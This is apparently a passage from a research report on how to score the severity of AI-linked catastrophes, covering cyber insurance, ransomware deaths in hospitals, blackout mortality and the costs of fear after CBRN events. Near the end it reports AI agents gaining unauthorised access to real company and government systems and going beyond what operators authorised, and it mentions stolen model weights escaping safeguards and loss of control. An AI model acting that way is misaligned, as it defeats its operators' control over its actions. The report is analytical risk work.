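Lloyd's estimates the loss to the whole economy, insured or not. Insurance covers much less. Businesses paid just over $9 billion for cyber insurance in 2022, about 0.25% of the $3.5 trillion loss in the Lloyd's scenario, and TechCentral's *Payment system cyberattack could cost world $3.5-trillion* (2023) reports that much of that loss would be uninsured.

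War exclusions remove some of the largest cyberattacks from coverage. Merck's insurers refused to pay for its NotPetya losses, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck because the exclusion dated from a time when war meant armed force, and the parties later settled. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A state-backed attack that cost trillions of dollars could easily fit that description, so the worst cyberattacks might barely appear in insurers' claims.

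In March 2026, Munich Re, which insures other insurers, warned that AI was making cyberattacks costlier and more effective. According to The Star's *Munich Re*, the company found that publicly reported ransomware attacks rose by nearly 50% in 2025. Munich Re also said that insurance covered almost half of losses from natural catastrophes that year but only a fraction of cyber risk. The company sells cyber insurance, so it benefits when businesses decide they need more. The rise in reported attacks also doesn't show how much AI contributed or whether each attack did more damage. Munich Re's claim that cybercrime would be the world's third-largest economy if it were a country implies trillions of dollars a year, several times the $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate.

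### Why insurers avoid CBRN attacks

Most property policies exclude CBRN attacks or cap the payment at a low amount, even though past attacks have killed few people. *Insurance and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risks* (2025), a joint report by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, and IFTRIP, an association of national terrorism insurance pools, cites a database of 273 successful attacks by groups and individuals from 1990 to 2023. The chemical, biological and radiological agents in those attacks killed 453 people, or about 13 a year worldwide.

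Insurers worry instead about a single attack that triggers claims on thousands of policies at once. The Geneva Association and IFTRIP use much the same three-part formula as Anterola and colleagues, and find every part harder to estimate for CBRN attacks than for ordinary terrorism. They add that anyone can design a scenario with extreme losses, so a large loss estimate means little unless the scenario is plausible.

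Two US Treasury scenarios show how insurance changes as attacks on an American nuclear power plant become more severe. In the first, the plant suffers heavy damage but releases little radiation. In the second, radiation contaminates large population centres.

| Who bears the loss | Little radiation released | Major release |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.7 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Federal terrorism insurance programme | $2.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
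| Levy on nuclear operators | None | $16.0 billion |
| Uninsured | $1.1 billion | $225.5 billion |
| Total | $4.6 billion | $245.9 billion |

The total loss in the second scenario is 54 times as large as in the first, but private insurers pay only about a third more. Using their payments as a severity score would make the two attacks look almost equally bad.

Coverage also depends on law. French property policies must cover CBRN terrorism, so when the state reinsurer modelled a radiological attack in central Paris, it estimated €10.7 billion of insured losses. About three-quarters was for property, mainly because 7,000 buildings would need decontamination. The French state and its reinsurer would pay 54% of the insured losses. The estimate leaves out deaths and injuries. Where policies exclude such attacks, the same contamination could produce almost no insured loss.

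The 2018 nerve agent poisonings in Salisbury, England, reportedly cost over £150 million in total, and insurance paid for little of the damage. Terrorism policies did not apply because the British government blamed the Russian state and did not class the attack as terrorism. Most business interruption policies required physical damage, but local businesses had mainly lost customers and access to their premises.

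Governments often step in where private insurers withdraw, but their limits don't indicate severity either. The American terrorism programme caps payments at $100 billion a year, less than half the loss in the worse nuclear scenario. Britain and Spain offer unlimited guarantees for some kinds of cover, but that doesn't mean terrorism could do more damage there than in the United States.

### What a catastrophe bond price reveals

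A catastrophe bond pays investors interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors will take on CBRN and cyber risks through these bonds if their losses are capped. Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurer, has a £100 million bond that covers both CBRN attacks and cyberterrorism. In 2023, the insurer Beazley arranged a $45 million bond for large cyber losses. These sums are tiny compared with the losses from such disasters, so the bonds show only that investors will accept a small share of the risk.

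The interest on a bond can look like a market estimate of danger. In 2017, the World Bank (2017) launched the first pandemic bonds, to raise emergency money for poor countries. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a directory of such deals, gives the figures for the two classes of bond:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $225 million | $95 million |
| Modelled expected loss | 3.57% | 7.74% |
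| Interest paid to investors | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Share lost after COVID-19 | 16.67% | 100% |

Investors in Class A received almost twice the modelled expected loss, assuming both figures are yearly, as they usually are. Some of the extra probably compensated them for doubts about the model, but the interest also depended on demand. The World Bank's bankers first suggested 12.25–13% for Class B, then lowered the rate while increasing the amount on offer, though the modelled risk had not changed. Donors also paid part of the interest, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020), so the price does not show what the countries at risk would have paid for protection.

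The price also depends on how likely an outbreak is to meet the contract's terms, which may have little to do with how much harm the disease does. Class A investors kept five-sixths of their money in the deadliest pandemic for decades because the contract limited their losses from any coronavirus. The bonds and some related contracts paid out $195.84 million, about 0.001% of Cutler and Summers's estimate of what COVID-19 would cost the United States alone. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had killed almost 1,400 people by June 2019 and spread to Uganda, but the bonds paid nothing because the outbreak did not meet all the conditions.

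## How many deaths do cyberattacks cause indirectly?

Cyberattacks have caused few known deaths. A London hospital has publicly connected one death to an attack, and researchers estimate that ransomware killed a few dozen older American hospital patients over six years. Judging by past power cuts with other causes, a cyberattack that blacked out much of the United States for a week might kill several thousand people. These deaths are indirect, meaning that people die because they lose heating, electricity or medical care. Two ways of counting such deaths can give totals that differ more than 40-fold for the same disaster.

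### Direct, attributed and excess deaths

Cyberattacks cause hardly any direct deaths, which are deaths that an event itself causes, such as a drowning in a flood or a fatal infection in an epidemic. An attributed death is one that a doctor, coroner or other official has examined and linked to the event, directly or indirectly. Officials can defend a count of attributed deaths case by case, but the count will miss someone who dies of heart failure at home during a power cut unless somebody asks whether the power cut contributed.

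Excess deaths are a statistical estimate that doesn't require an explanation for any single death:

excess deaths = deaths observed − deaths expected without the event

The expected number is called the baseline. Researchers usually estimate it from deaths in the same weeks of earlier years and adjust for population changes and long-term trends. Suppose a region normally has 1,000 deaths in a week, and 1,150 people die in the week of a blackout. The excess is 150 deaths, even if coroners linked only 20 to the blackout. If the population has aged and the right baseline is 1,050, the excess falls to 100.

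Random variation in weekly deaths can hide a small effect. In a region that averages 1,000 deaths a week, chance alone would put the total between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of weeks, and weather and flu widen that range. A cyberattack that killed 20 people there would not show up in the total.

The estimate also depends on how long after an attack researchers count deaths. If a power cut kills people who would have died two weeks later anyway, deaths rise during the cut and then fall below normal. A one-week count includes all of these deaths, but over two months the rise and fall nearly cancel out. However, a one-week count misses a patient who dies six months later because a hospital postponed a cancer operation.

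### What happens to patients in attacked hospitals

The best evidence on hospitals comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals. Ransomware locks an organisation's computers until the organisation pays, so hospital staff may lose access to patient records, scans and test results. The paper used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, to test whether patients already in hospital when an attack began became more likely to die there.

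Comparing these patients only with earlier patients at the same hospital would be misleading, because people with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any particular day and tend to be sicker. The researchers therefore measured the same gap at 873 similar hospitals that were not attacked, in the same states as the 148 attacked hospitals but in different regions.

At the attacked hospitals, patients present on the day of the attack were 4.0 percentage points more likely to die in hospital than recent patients whose stays had already ended. At the comparison hospitals, that gap was 2.8 points. The difference of 1.2 points is the estimated effect of the attack, or 1.3 points after adjusting for how ill the patients were and what treatment they received. The usual death rate was 3.7%, so the attacks raised it by about a third. When Neprash and colleagues instead used hospitals that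 were attacked later as the comparison group, the effect was 1.4 points.

The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points. An earlier version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021. Its main effect was only 0.8 points and not quite statistically significant, but the effect was 1.3 to 1.9 points for the 31 attacks that led hospitals to turn away ambulances or delay care.

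The earlier version also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. One possible reason is that some patients who died during the attacks would have died within weeks anyway. The 30-day measure may also be too noisy to reveal a small effect. If the attacks mostly brought deaths forward by a few weeks, a scale that counts years of life lost would rate them as much less severe than one that counts deaths.

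Nearby hospitals took in most of the patients that attacked hospitals could not treat. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in the nearby hospitals, which suggests that a local attack does less harm when those hospitals have spare capacity. An attack that disabled every hospital in a region would remove that protection, so multiplying the harm from one hospital by 50 could underestimate the total. Neprash is now leading a study of rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

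SecureWorld (2024) reports an estimate that ransomware killed 42–67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. That range seems to match the smaller effects in the earlier version of the study. Applying the published effects to the same number of patients would give about 70–77 deaths, or roughly one per attack. Deaths among patients with other insurance must add to the total, but even if the total were ten times as high, the average attack would only just reach level 2 of 5 on the British scale for deaths.

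### The Düsseldorf and London cases

In September 2020, ransomware disabled Düsseldorf University Hospital. An ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm had to go to a hospital 32 kilometres away, and she died. CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, an entry in a legal database, notes that the attackers had apparently meant to hit a university. The attackers handed over the decryption key when police told them they had disabled a hospital.

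A woman died after a cyberattack delayed her care, and prosecutors considered charging the hackers with negligent homicide. After two months, the prosecutor Markus Hartmann concluded that her illness was the sole cause of death and that the delay had made no difference. Many news outlets had already reported the case as the first death from a cyberattack. Pressman (2020), in *Fact check*, pointed out that Microsoft still cited it after Hartmann's conclusion as an example of the dangers of cyberattacks.

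The evidence for the London death is stronger. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider* reports that the two worst-affected hospital groups postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. King's College Hospital investigated one patient's unexpected death and named a long wait for a blood test result as one of several contributing factors. According to Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025), this was the first time health officials had publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused or contributed to a death.

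"Contributed to" is weaker than "caused", so counting this case as one full death somewhat overstates the attack's role. But the attack also harmed people who survived. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* cites a count of nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack, 170 of which harmed patients. One of those cases was severe, 14 were moderate and the rest were minor. The death and the severe case together are far below the American state laws' threshold of 50 people dead or seriously injured.

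Cyberattacks have probably caused more deaths than have been confirmed. Michigan Public (2023) reported that hospitals have reasons to avoid publicising a death, including lawsuits, privacy law and damage to their reputation. It mentions an Alabama family who sued a hospital where their baby died during a ransomware attack.

The February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare caused a much larger disruption but left no clear death toll. The company processes insurance claims and prescriptions across the United States, and the attack left many pharmacies and hospitals unable to check coverage or get paid. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported effects on patient care, such as delays in authorising treatment. Some patients may well have died after going without a drug or a procedure. But about 59,000 Americans die in an average week, so 300 extra deaths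 would be hard to detect. And because the attack affected the whole country, researchers would struggle to find unaffected hospitals for comparison.

### Deaths in power cuts that hackers didn't cause

No cyberattack has caused a long blackout over a large area, so the evidence has to come from storms and accidents.

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017 and destroyed most of its power grid. The government's death count stayed at 64 for months, partly because doctors had little guidance on recording a disaster's role in a death. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 excess deaths through February 2018 (95% confidence interval 2,658–3,290). The government adopted that estimate, which is 46 times its earlier count.

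Estimates of excess deaths from Hurricane Maria also differed. Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households in 2018 and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017. Their interval was wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the households had reported only a few dozen deaths. The George Washington team used death records, which are far more complete, and had to account for the many people who left the island. Those departures lowered the expected number of deaths, so ignoring them would have made the excess look too small.

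In February 2021, a winter storm caused days of power cuts across Texas. The state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from cold. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 excess deaths, with a range of 426–978. Both figures include deaths that the power cuts didn't cause, such as some on icy roads.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 is a clearer example because there was no storm. About 60 million people lost power, most of them for less than a day, and investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. News reports linked about eight deaths to the blackout, from causes such as generator fumes, a fire and failed home medical equipment. This figure counts deaths attributed to the blackout, so it can't be compared directly with the estimates of excess deaths for Puerto Rico and Texas.

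### A week without power for 100 million people

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which published the cybercrime and computer worm estimates, also published Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* in July 2026. The paper counts an AI-enabled attack on the American grid as catastrophic if it causes $100 billion of economic damage, and estimates that this would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week.

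That is 700 million person-days without power, which implies damage of about $143 per person-day. Van der Merwe calculates that this would be about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, which is at most about 56,000 customer-days.

The size of a blackout that would cause $100 billion of damage depends heavily on the assumed damage per day. In a 2015 scenario from Lloyd's, a cyberattack cut power to 93 million Americans for an average of about four days and cost $243 billion over five years, or roughly $650 per person-day. At that rate, a blackout affecting 100 million people would cause $100 billion of damage in only a day and a half.

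Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at the grid. An AI system that let less skilled attackers do this much damage would probably pose worse dangers elsewhere. The most powerful states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but fear of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside wartime. He suggests that attacks that cause $10 billion in damage, which look easier to carry out, may give more useful thresholds. GovAI sets all these thresholds in dollars, so estimating deaths requires another step.

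### From person-days to deaths

Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States caused about 90 excess deaths in New York City over two days. Around 8 million people lost power for about a day each, so the rate was 90 ÷ 8 million, or about 11 deaths per million person-days. At that rate, GovAI's blackout would cause about 7,900 deaths.

The table repeats the calculation for other outages, using rough estimates of how many people lost power and for how long. For Texas, the estimate is 20 million people for an average of 42 hours, and for Puerto Rico it is 3.3 million people for 84 days. For Spain and Portugal, the average outage is put at half a day.

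| Outage and type of count | Deaths | Million person-days | Deaths per million person-days | Implied deaths in GovAI's blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York 2003, excess | 90 | 8 | 11 | 7,900 |
| Texas 2021, excess | 702 | 35 | 20 | 14,000 |
| Texas 2021, attributed | 246 | 35 | 7 | 4,900 |
| Puerto Rico 2017, excess | 2,975 | 277 | 11 | 7,500 |
| Puerto Rico 2017, attributed | 64 | 277 | 0.2 | 160 |
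| Spain and Portugal 2025, attributed | 8 | 30 | 0.3 | 190 |

The excess counts give 7,500–14,000 deaths, a surprisingly narrow range for three such different disasters, though some of the agreement is luck. The Texas and Puerto Rico figures include deaths from the storms themselves, so they probably overstate how many deaths a power cut alone would cause. The Puerto Rico rate is also a little too high because the average outage covers only the period to the end of 2017, while the death toll runs to February 2018.

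The calculation also assumes that the seventh day without power is as deadly as the first. It may be deadlier, because hospital generators run out of fuel and water systems fail. Or daily deaths may fall as people move in with relatives and rescuers reach the sick, although rescuers could help much less if a third of the country had lost power. Weather could matter more than either of these effects. Security Magazine's *Thousands Could Die in Power Grid Attack* (2012) reports a National Academy of Sciences finding that a long blackout in extreme heat or cold could cause "hundreds or even thousands of deaths". That range is lower than most of the excess death counts imply. A toll of 1,000 to 20,000 seems plausible for the blackout in GovAI's scenario.

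### How indirect deaths change a cyberattack's score

If excess deaths are included, a week-long outage costing $100 billion could easily kill more people than an epidemic with 5,000 deaths. Counting only direct deaths would make the outage look almost harmless by comparison. Valued at the official US figures for a life, 7,900 deaths would also roughly double the outage's cost.

GovAI's blackout would probably cause enough deaths to count as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but not enough financial damage. The state laws set thresholds of $1 billion in damage and 50 deaths, which blackouts would reach at similar sizes. At $143 per person-day and 11 deaths per million person-days, a blackout that caused $1 billion of damage would cause about 80 deaths, and it would pass 50 deaths at around $640 million. However, a court might not accept deaths that are only statistical estimates,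 since nobody could name the victims.

The eight deaths attributed to the Spanish and Portuguese blackout would put it at level 1 on the British scale. At the New York rate, a blackout of that size would cause about 340 excess deaths, which is level 4. A blackout of the whole of Britain would pass 1,000 deaths, the start of level 5, after about 32 hours. The British scale counts only deaths "directly attributable" to an incident, which could exclude most of these deaths, although a national power failure is already level 5 overall.

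American officials have been stricter still about counting deaths. *Physical Attack on the Power Grid*, a chapter of the US national risk assessment, covers an attack that cuts power to at least one metropolitan area for three hours or more. Its low, best and high estimates of deaths are all zero, but its high estimate of injuries and illnesses is 400. The high figure for injuries comes from excess hospital admissions for breathing problems in New York during the 2003 blackout, according to notes in a later draft, *Physical Attack on the Power Grid* (2015). Officials counted these excess illnesses but no deaths, although Anderson and Bell had found about 90 excess deaths in the city over the same two days.

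### Are pandemics counted as generously?

The usual figure for COVID-19, the WHO's 22.1 million deaths, is an estimate of excess deaths, which include indirect ones. It isn't directly comparable with the figure of one death from the Synnovis attack, which includes only confirmed deaths.

Planning scenarios, by contrast, can leave out indirect deaths. The 840,000 deaths in Britain's pandemic scenario are all from the disease itself, so they exclude heart attack patients who die because they can't get an ambulance. A count of excess deaths for the same pandemic might be higher, though it would also subtract deaths that the pandemic prevented, such as those from car crashes when there is less traffic.

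Neither kind of count usually includes harm that develops slowly. The Record reports that British officials expect that a severe ransomware attack on the health service would leave backlogs of planned care that could last years, and that some illnesses would get worse or go undiagnosed in the meantime. A pandemic leaves similar backlogs, so an analyst comparing the two should count deaths over the same period after each, such as five years.

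At the New York rate, a week without power for all 67 million people in Britain would cause about 5,300 excess deaths. Even with this higher estimate for the blackout, the pandemic scenario would kill about 160 times as many people, counting only those who die of the disease.

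## How should fear, disruption and contamination be counted?

Some chemical, biological and radiological events kill very few people but fill hospitals, close buildings for years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A scale that counts only deaths rates them as minor. The scale should include this other harm, but most of it can be counted as illness and economic loss. A separate score for fear would be hard to estimate and could easily count the same harm twice.

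### Three events with few deaths

In March 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and senators. In September 1987, scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine without knowing it was radioactive, and the contents spread through homes and junkyards.

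| | Tokyo, 1995 | Anthrax letters, 2001 | Goiânia, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 12–14 | 5 | 4 |
| Confirmed harm or exposure | 1,046 admitted to hospital | 22 ill | 249 contaminated |
| People seeking or offered care or tests | 5,510 | Over 20,000 | Over 112,000 |
| Closures | Subway stations, briefly | US Capitol, postal centres | 41 houses evacuated |
| Clean-up | No agreed figure | About $320 million | 3,500 cubic metres of waste |

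Most of the Tokyo and anthrax figures come from Stone (2007), *The “Worried Well” Response to CBRN Events*, a study for the US Air Force. The Goiânia figures come from *Radiation sources*, an article by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sources differ on how many people died in the Tokyo attack. *Domestic Terrorism With Chemical or Biological Agents* gives 12, *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020) gives 13, and *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack* (Jiji Press) gives 14, partly because one victim died of her injuries 25 years later.

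On the British scale for deaths, Tokyo is at level 2 of 5 and the other two are at level 1. None comes near the threshold of thousands of casualties in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Tokyo would probably meet the casualty threshold in the American state laws, but only because those laws count serious injuries as well as deaths. Doctors classed 54 patients as severely or critically ill.

The anthrax letters show how much a death count can miss. CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2012) reports a clean-up estimate of $320 million, and Geneva Association and IFTRIP put medical spending at about $177 million, for a total of about $497 million. At $14.2 million a life, the five deaths come to $71 million. Valuing the illness of all 17 survivors at the Transportation Department's highest rate for injuries would add $143 million. That would bring the human harm to $214 million, less than half of the combined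 clean-up and medical bill.

### Who goes to hospital, and why

Ambulances brought only 688 of the people who reached Tokyo's hospitals and clinics. Another 4,812 came on foot, by taxi or by car, so no ambulance crew had sorted the urgent cases from the rest. St. Luke's Hospital received 500 patients within an hour, and 110 of its staff later reported symptoms of exposure.

Emergency planners often call people who seek care without serious exposure the "worried well". Several authors say that three-quarters or more of the Tokyo patients were in this group. Stone tried to trace these claims and found little evidence for them. One widely repeated figure rests on a report he could not obtain, and some researchers seem to have counted everyone sent home the same day as worried well. Some of those people were ill. A hospital told one man who was vomiting and had trouble seeing that he had a cold,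 and he still had eye problems more than a decade later.

Symptoms are often not enough to tell whether someone was exposed to radiation. *Health implications of radiological terrorism* notes that anxiety can cause nausea, diarrhoea and fast breathing in unexposed people, and that doctors may mistake these for effects of radiation. Frightened people can't be expected to tell the difference themselves.

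Many people also came because officials told them to, particularly after the anthrax letters. In Goiânia, the authorities sealed off streets overnight without explanation and sent people to a stadium for screening if they might have been exposed. Stone cites an IAEA finding that 74% of those screened came of their own accord, out of fear of radiation, but argues that the government's behaviour did much to frighten them. Some wanted proof to show others that they were free of contamination, and the government issued certificates saying so to 8,000 people.

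For each person with confirmed harm or exposure, about 5 people sought or were offered care in Tokyo, 450 in Goiânia and 900 after the anthrax letters. *Radiation emergency preparedness in the middle east* claims that psychological casualties of radiation events routinely outnumber physical ones tenfold. The three ratios and that claim all measure slightly different things, but the ratios vary far too much for anyone to estimate fear by multiplying casualties by a fixed number.

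Whether a patient was right to worry hardly matters for a severity scale, because a crowded emergency room delays care for everyone in it. However, Stone doubts that the anthrax letters seriously strained American hospitals, and he found no scientifically valid study of how unexposed people behave after such events.

### Avoided towns and closed buildings

Fear also changes what people buy and where they go. Hotels expelled Goiânia residents who had lost their homes in the clean-up, and sales of goods from the city fell by an estimated 25–50%. In a life sciences company's rough estimate, lost tourism and trade made up much of the cost of the Salisbury poisonings, which led to one death.

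Contamination can make buildings unusable even if nobody is afraid of them. After the anthrax letters, officials tested 26 buildings and decontaminated seven. The two large postal centres were among the most expensive to decontaminate, and the one in Washington stayed closed for more than two years. Laboratories ran over a million tests on 125,000 samples, according to Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011).

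The cost of contaminated property depends heavily on how long it stays closed. Suppose a district's buildings are worth $10 billion and earn $500 million a year in rent. Closing them for two years costs about $1 billion in lost rent, plus the cost of cleaning. Abandoning them costs $10 billion. The same amount of radioactive contamination could lead to either result, depending on how much radiation the government allows when people return.

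A speaker at a National Academies workshop summed up the problem of deciding how far to clean up as "How clean is clean?" (*Capabilities for Effective Response to an International CBRN Event*). In Goiânia, politicians and the public demanded very strict cleanup limits. The IAEA says these limits were well below what a cost-benefit analysis would have produced, and it attributes the volume of waste, which filled more than 275 lorries, directly to them. Workers demolished seven houses, but people could return to 30 of the 41 evacuated houses after two weeks.

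Part of the damage in Goiânia came from the response. That damage still belongs in the total, because the city had to pay for it and another frightened city would probably make similar choices. But an analyst should state the clean-up standard beside the score, just as an analyst estimating the harm from a pandemic should state how soon people are assumed to respond.

### Attempts to put a price on fear

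In 2007, Rosoff and von Winterfeldt modelled a radiological attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. They expected high radiation doses only in a small area, and tens or at most hundreds of eventual cancers. But they estimated that decontamination and closing the ports would cause economic losses in the tens of billions of dollars. Valued at $14.2 million a life, even 500 fatal cancers would amount to about $7 billion.

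A port closure is disruption that would happen even if the public stayed calm. Giesecke and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of fear in a 2012 study of a similar attack on downtown Los Angeles. They asked Americans how much extra pay they would want to work in the area and how large a discount they would want on goods from there, then put the answers into a model of the regional economy. In the model, these reactions did much more damage over the long run than the temporary loss of buildings and workers. The survey answers were hypothetical, though, and people may return to a place sooner than they expect to.

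Insurers' estimates leave out most of the harm from fear, disruption and contamination. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing AI risks, quotes a US Treasury request for insurers to estimate their losses from a radiological attack. The request covers property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation inside the contaminated zone. If a hotel a mile outside the zone lost all its guests, its losses would not count.

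Some governments score fear separately. Britain's current register has its public behaviour dimension, and the 2011 American assessment has a column for psychological distress. Homeland Security filled that column with a formula:

people significantly distressed = *F* × (5 × deaths + injuries + ½ × people displaced)

*F* runs from 1.0 for familiar events to 1.3 for unfamiliar ones. With 4 deaths, 28 people with radiation burns and 200 evacuated, Goiânia gets 1.3 × (20 + 28 + 100), or about 190 distressed people. The anthrax letters get about 55. Not all of the 112,000 people who queued at the stadium in Goiânia were significantly distressed, but 190 looks far too low. The formula calculates distress almost entirely from casualties and evacuations, so it adds little in the cases where a separate column would be most useful.

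Distress can instead be counted as illness. Sugiyama and colleagues found that 35.1% of responses from Tokyo survivors, 5–14 years after the attack, showed a post-traumatic stress response on a standard questionnaire. If that share applied to all 6,226 people who reported injuries to the police, ten years of symptoms would cost about $437 million, using Cutler and Summers's value of $20,000 for a year of anxiety or depression. The 13 deaths would cost $91 million at the $7 million they assign to each.

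But only 747 survivors, or 12%, took part in the study, and people with lasting symptoms may have been more likely to answer. An earlier study that Stone cites found that under 3% of victims met the full criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Using 3% reduces the cost to about $37 million, well below the value of the deaths. So whether distress was the largest harm in Tokyo depends on which survivors answered and how researchers defined the illness.

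### Should fear count at all?

People who can't sleep or use the subway for years have suffered a real injury, and a scale that ignores them counts the Tokyo subway attack as 13 deaths and little else. Such a scale seems to measure the wrong thing, especially for chemical and radiological attacks, because the Geneva Association and IFTRIP describe terror and attention as the main goals of most groups that would carry them out.

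One objection to counting fear is that it may help attackers. If governments rate an attack as severe because it frightens people, the attackers can point to the rating as proof of success, and scores might even encourage them to choose whatever frightens people most. This is a good reason to be careful about publishing fear scores and about overreacting to small attacks, but a weaker reason to leave this harm out of private planning, since people would be just as frightened if nobody counted their fear.

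Fear also varies with what people hear. One headline about Goiânia said that nobody could live in the contaminated areas for over 100 years, but the authorities lifted restrictions on the main ones within three months. Stone blames officials more than journalists, who mostly repeated the contradictory information they received. The same release could therefore score higher in a country with a confused government than in one with a trusted spokesperson. A developer would have trouble separating the danger its AI model adds from the effect of how well officials communicate.

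Alarm is sometimes less widespread than it looks, and it is not always harmful. In one poll during the anthrax scare, only 2% of Americans had bought antibiotics. At the contaminated Washington postal centre, only 64% of workers followed the recommended course, and more fear might have protected some of them. In a pandemic, frightened people stay at home and infect fewer others. *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model* (2025) links disease and fear by letting fear pass between simulated people and through broadcasters, but the way fear spreads in the model is an assumption.

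Double counting is the most practical problem. If tourists avoid a town and its hotels lose $100 million, that loss is already in the economic total. Adding points for "public fear" because the tourists stayed away counts the loss again. So does adding the fall in the hotels' market value, which mostly reflects the same lost income. The tourists spend some of the money at hotels elsewhere, so the country loses less than the town.

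The better approach is to count lasting distress as illness, and avoidance and clean-up as economic loss, giving a range for each estimate. This leaves out brief alarm and damaged trust in government. Both are real, but nobody can yet measure them well enough to put them on the scale.

### Do cyberattacks cause the same kind of fear?

CSTS's *Psychological and Behavioral Issues Healthcare Providers Need to Know about CBRN Events* says that man-made events often have worse psychological effects, and Stone adds that people fear dangers more when they are invisible, unfamiliar and hard to understand. Cyberattacks are all of these things, but most threaten a person's money or routine, and few make people fear that they have already been fatally exposed.

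Experiments suggest that the immediate reaction to cyberterrorism can still be strong. Gross, Canetti and Vashdi reported in 2017 that Israelis who saw simulated news of cyberterrorism became more anxious and more supportive of forceful government policies, much as people do after conventional terrorism. But anxiety just after a video is weak evidence of how people feel months later, and there is no cyber equivalent of the ten-year Tokyo survey.

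Cyberattacks can change behaviour. When ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut a major American fuel pipeline for several days in May 2021, drivers rushed to fill their tanks and thousands of petrol stations ran dry, including some in Florida, which gets most of its fuel by ship. Supplies recovered within weeks. The attack left no contamination, so drivers had no reason to avoid the petrol stations afterward.

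A company can restore disabled computers from a backup, but stolen secrets can't be made private again, so their theft can do more lasting harm. A hacker took the records of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and in 2020 began blackmailing them one by one. If a tenth of them had a year of anxiety as a result, the harm would be $66 million using Cutler and Summers's values, equivalent to about nine deaths.

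## How should cyber capability be scored when it enables other disasters?

A cyberattack that does little damage itself can still make another disaster more likely or more deadly. Analysts should count the resulting deaths once, under the disaster that kills people, and show the cyber contribution on a separate line excluded from the total. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, gained unauthorised access to real company and government systems. Reports of these incidents are good evidence that agents can gain access, but they describe no deaths, so they are a weak basis for estimating how much harm would follow.

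### Routes from a cyberattack to something worse

An attacker could steal dangerous data, such as research that would help someone make a weapon, or the weights of an advanced AI model, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The theft might do the victim very little harm but make a later attack more likely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) models CBRN risk as a direct path from an AI model's abilities to the release of an agent and then to mass injury and death. Stealing the weights would add a step before that path begins, and a table that scores cyber and CBRN separately could easily omit that step.

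A cyberattack during an epidemic could stop laboratories from sharing test results or ambulances from finding patients, and more people would die even though the attack infected nobody.

False signals in a nuclear warning system could convince leaders that an attack has begun. In 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly reported American missile launches, and the officer on duty correctly judged it a false alarm. A technical fault caused that alarm, but a hacker's false signal would also do harm only if people acted on it. If cyberattacks raised the yearly chance of a war that kills 500 million people by one in ten million, they would add 50 expected deaths a year, but nobody can estimate a probability that small. The UK Government lists a nuclear miscalculation between other countries among Britain's most significant risks, with an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 1–5%, but its guide doesn't estimate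 how much cyberattacks contribute.

An AI agent could also start any of these chains without a human attacker, by going beyond what its operator authorised. A United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

### How an event tree counts the deaths

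An event tree is a diagram that starts with one event and splits at each uncertain step. The analyst gives every branch a probability, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and multiplies the result by the harm at the end.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each year of a biological attack. If one happens, there is a 10% chance that a cyberattack disables emergency services at the same time. The biological attack kills 3,000 people if emergency services are working and 5,000 if they are not.

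| Path | Yearly chance | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biological attack | 99% | 0 | 0 |
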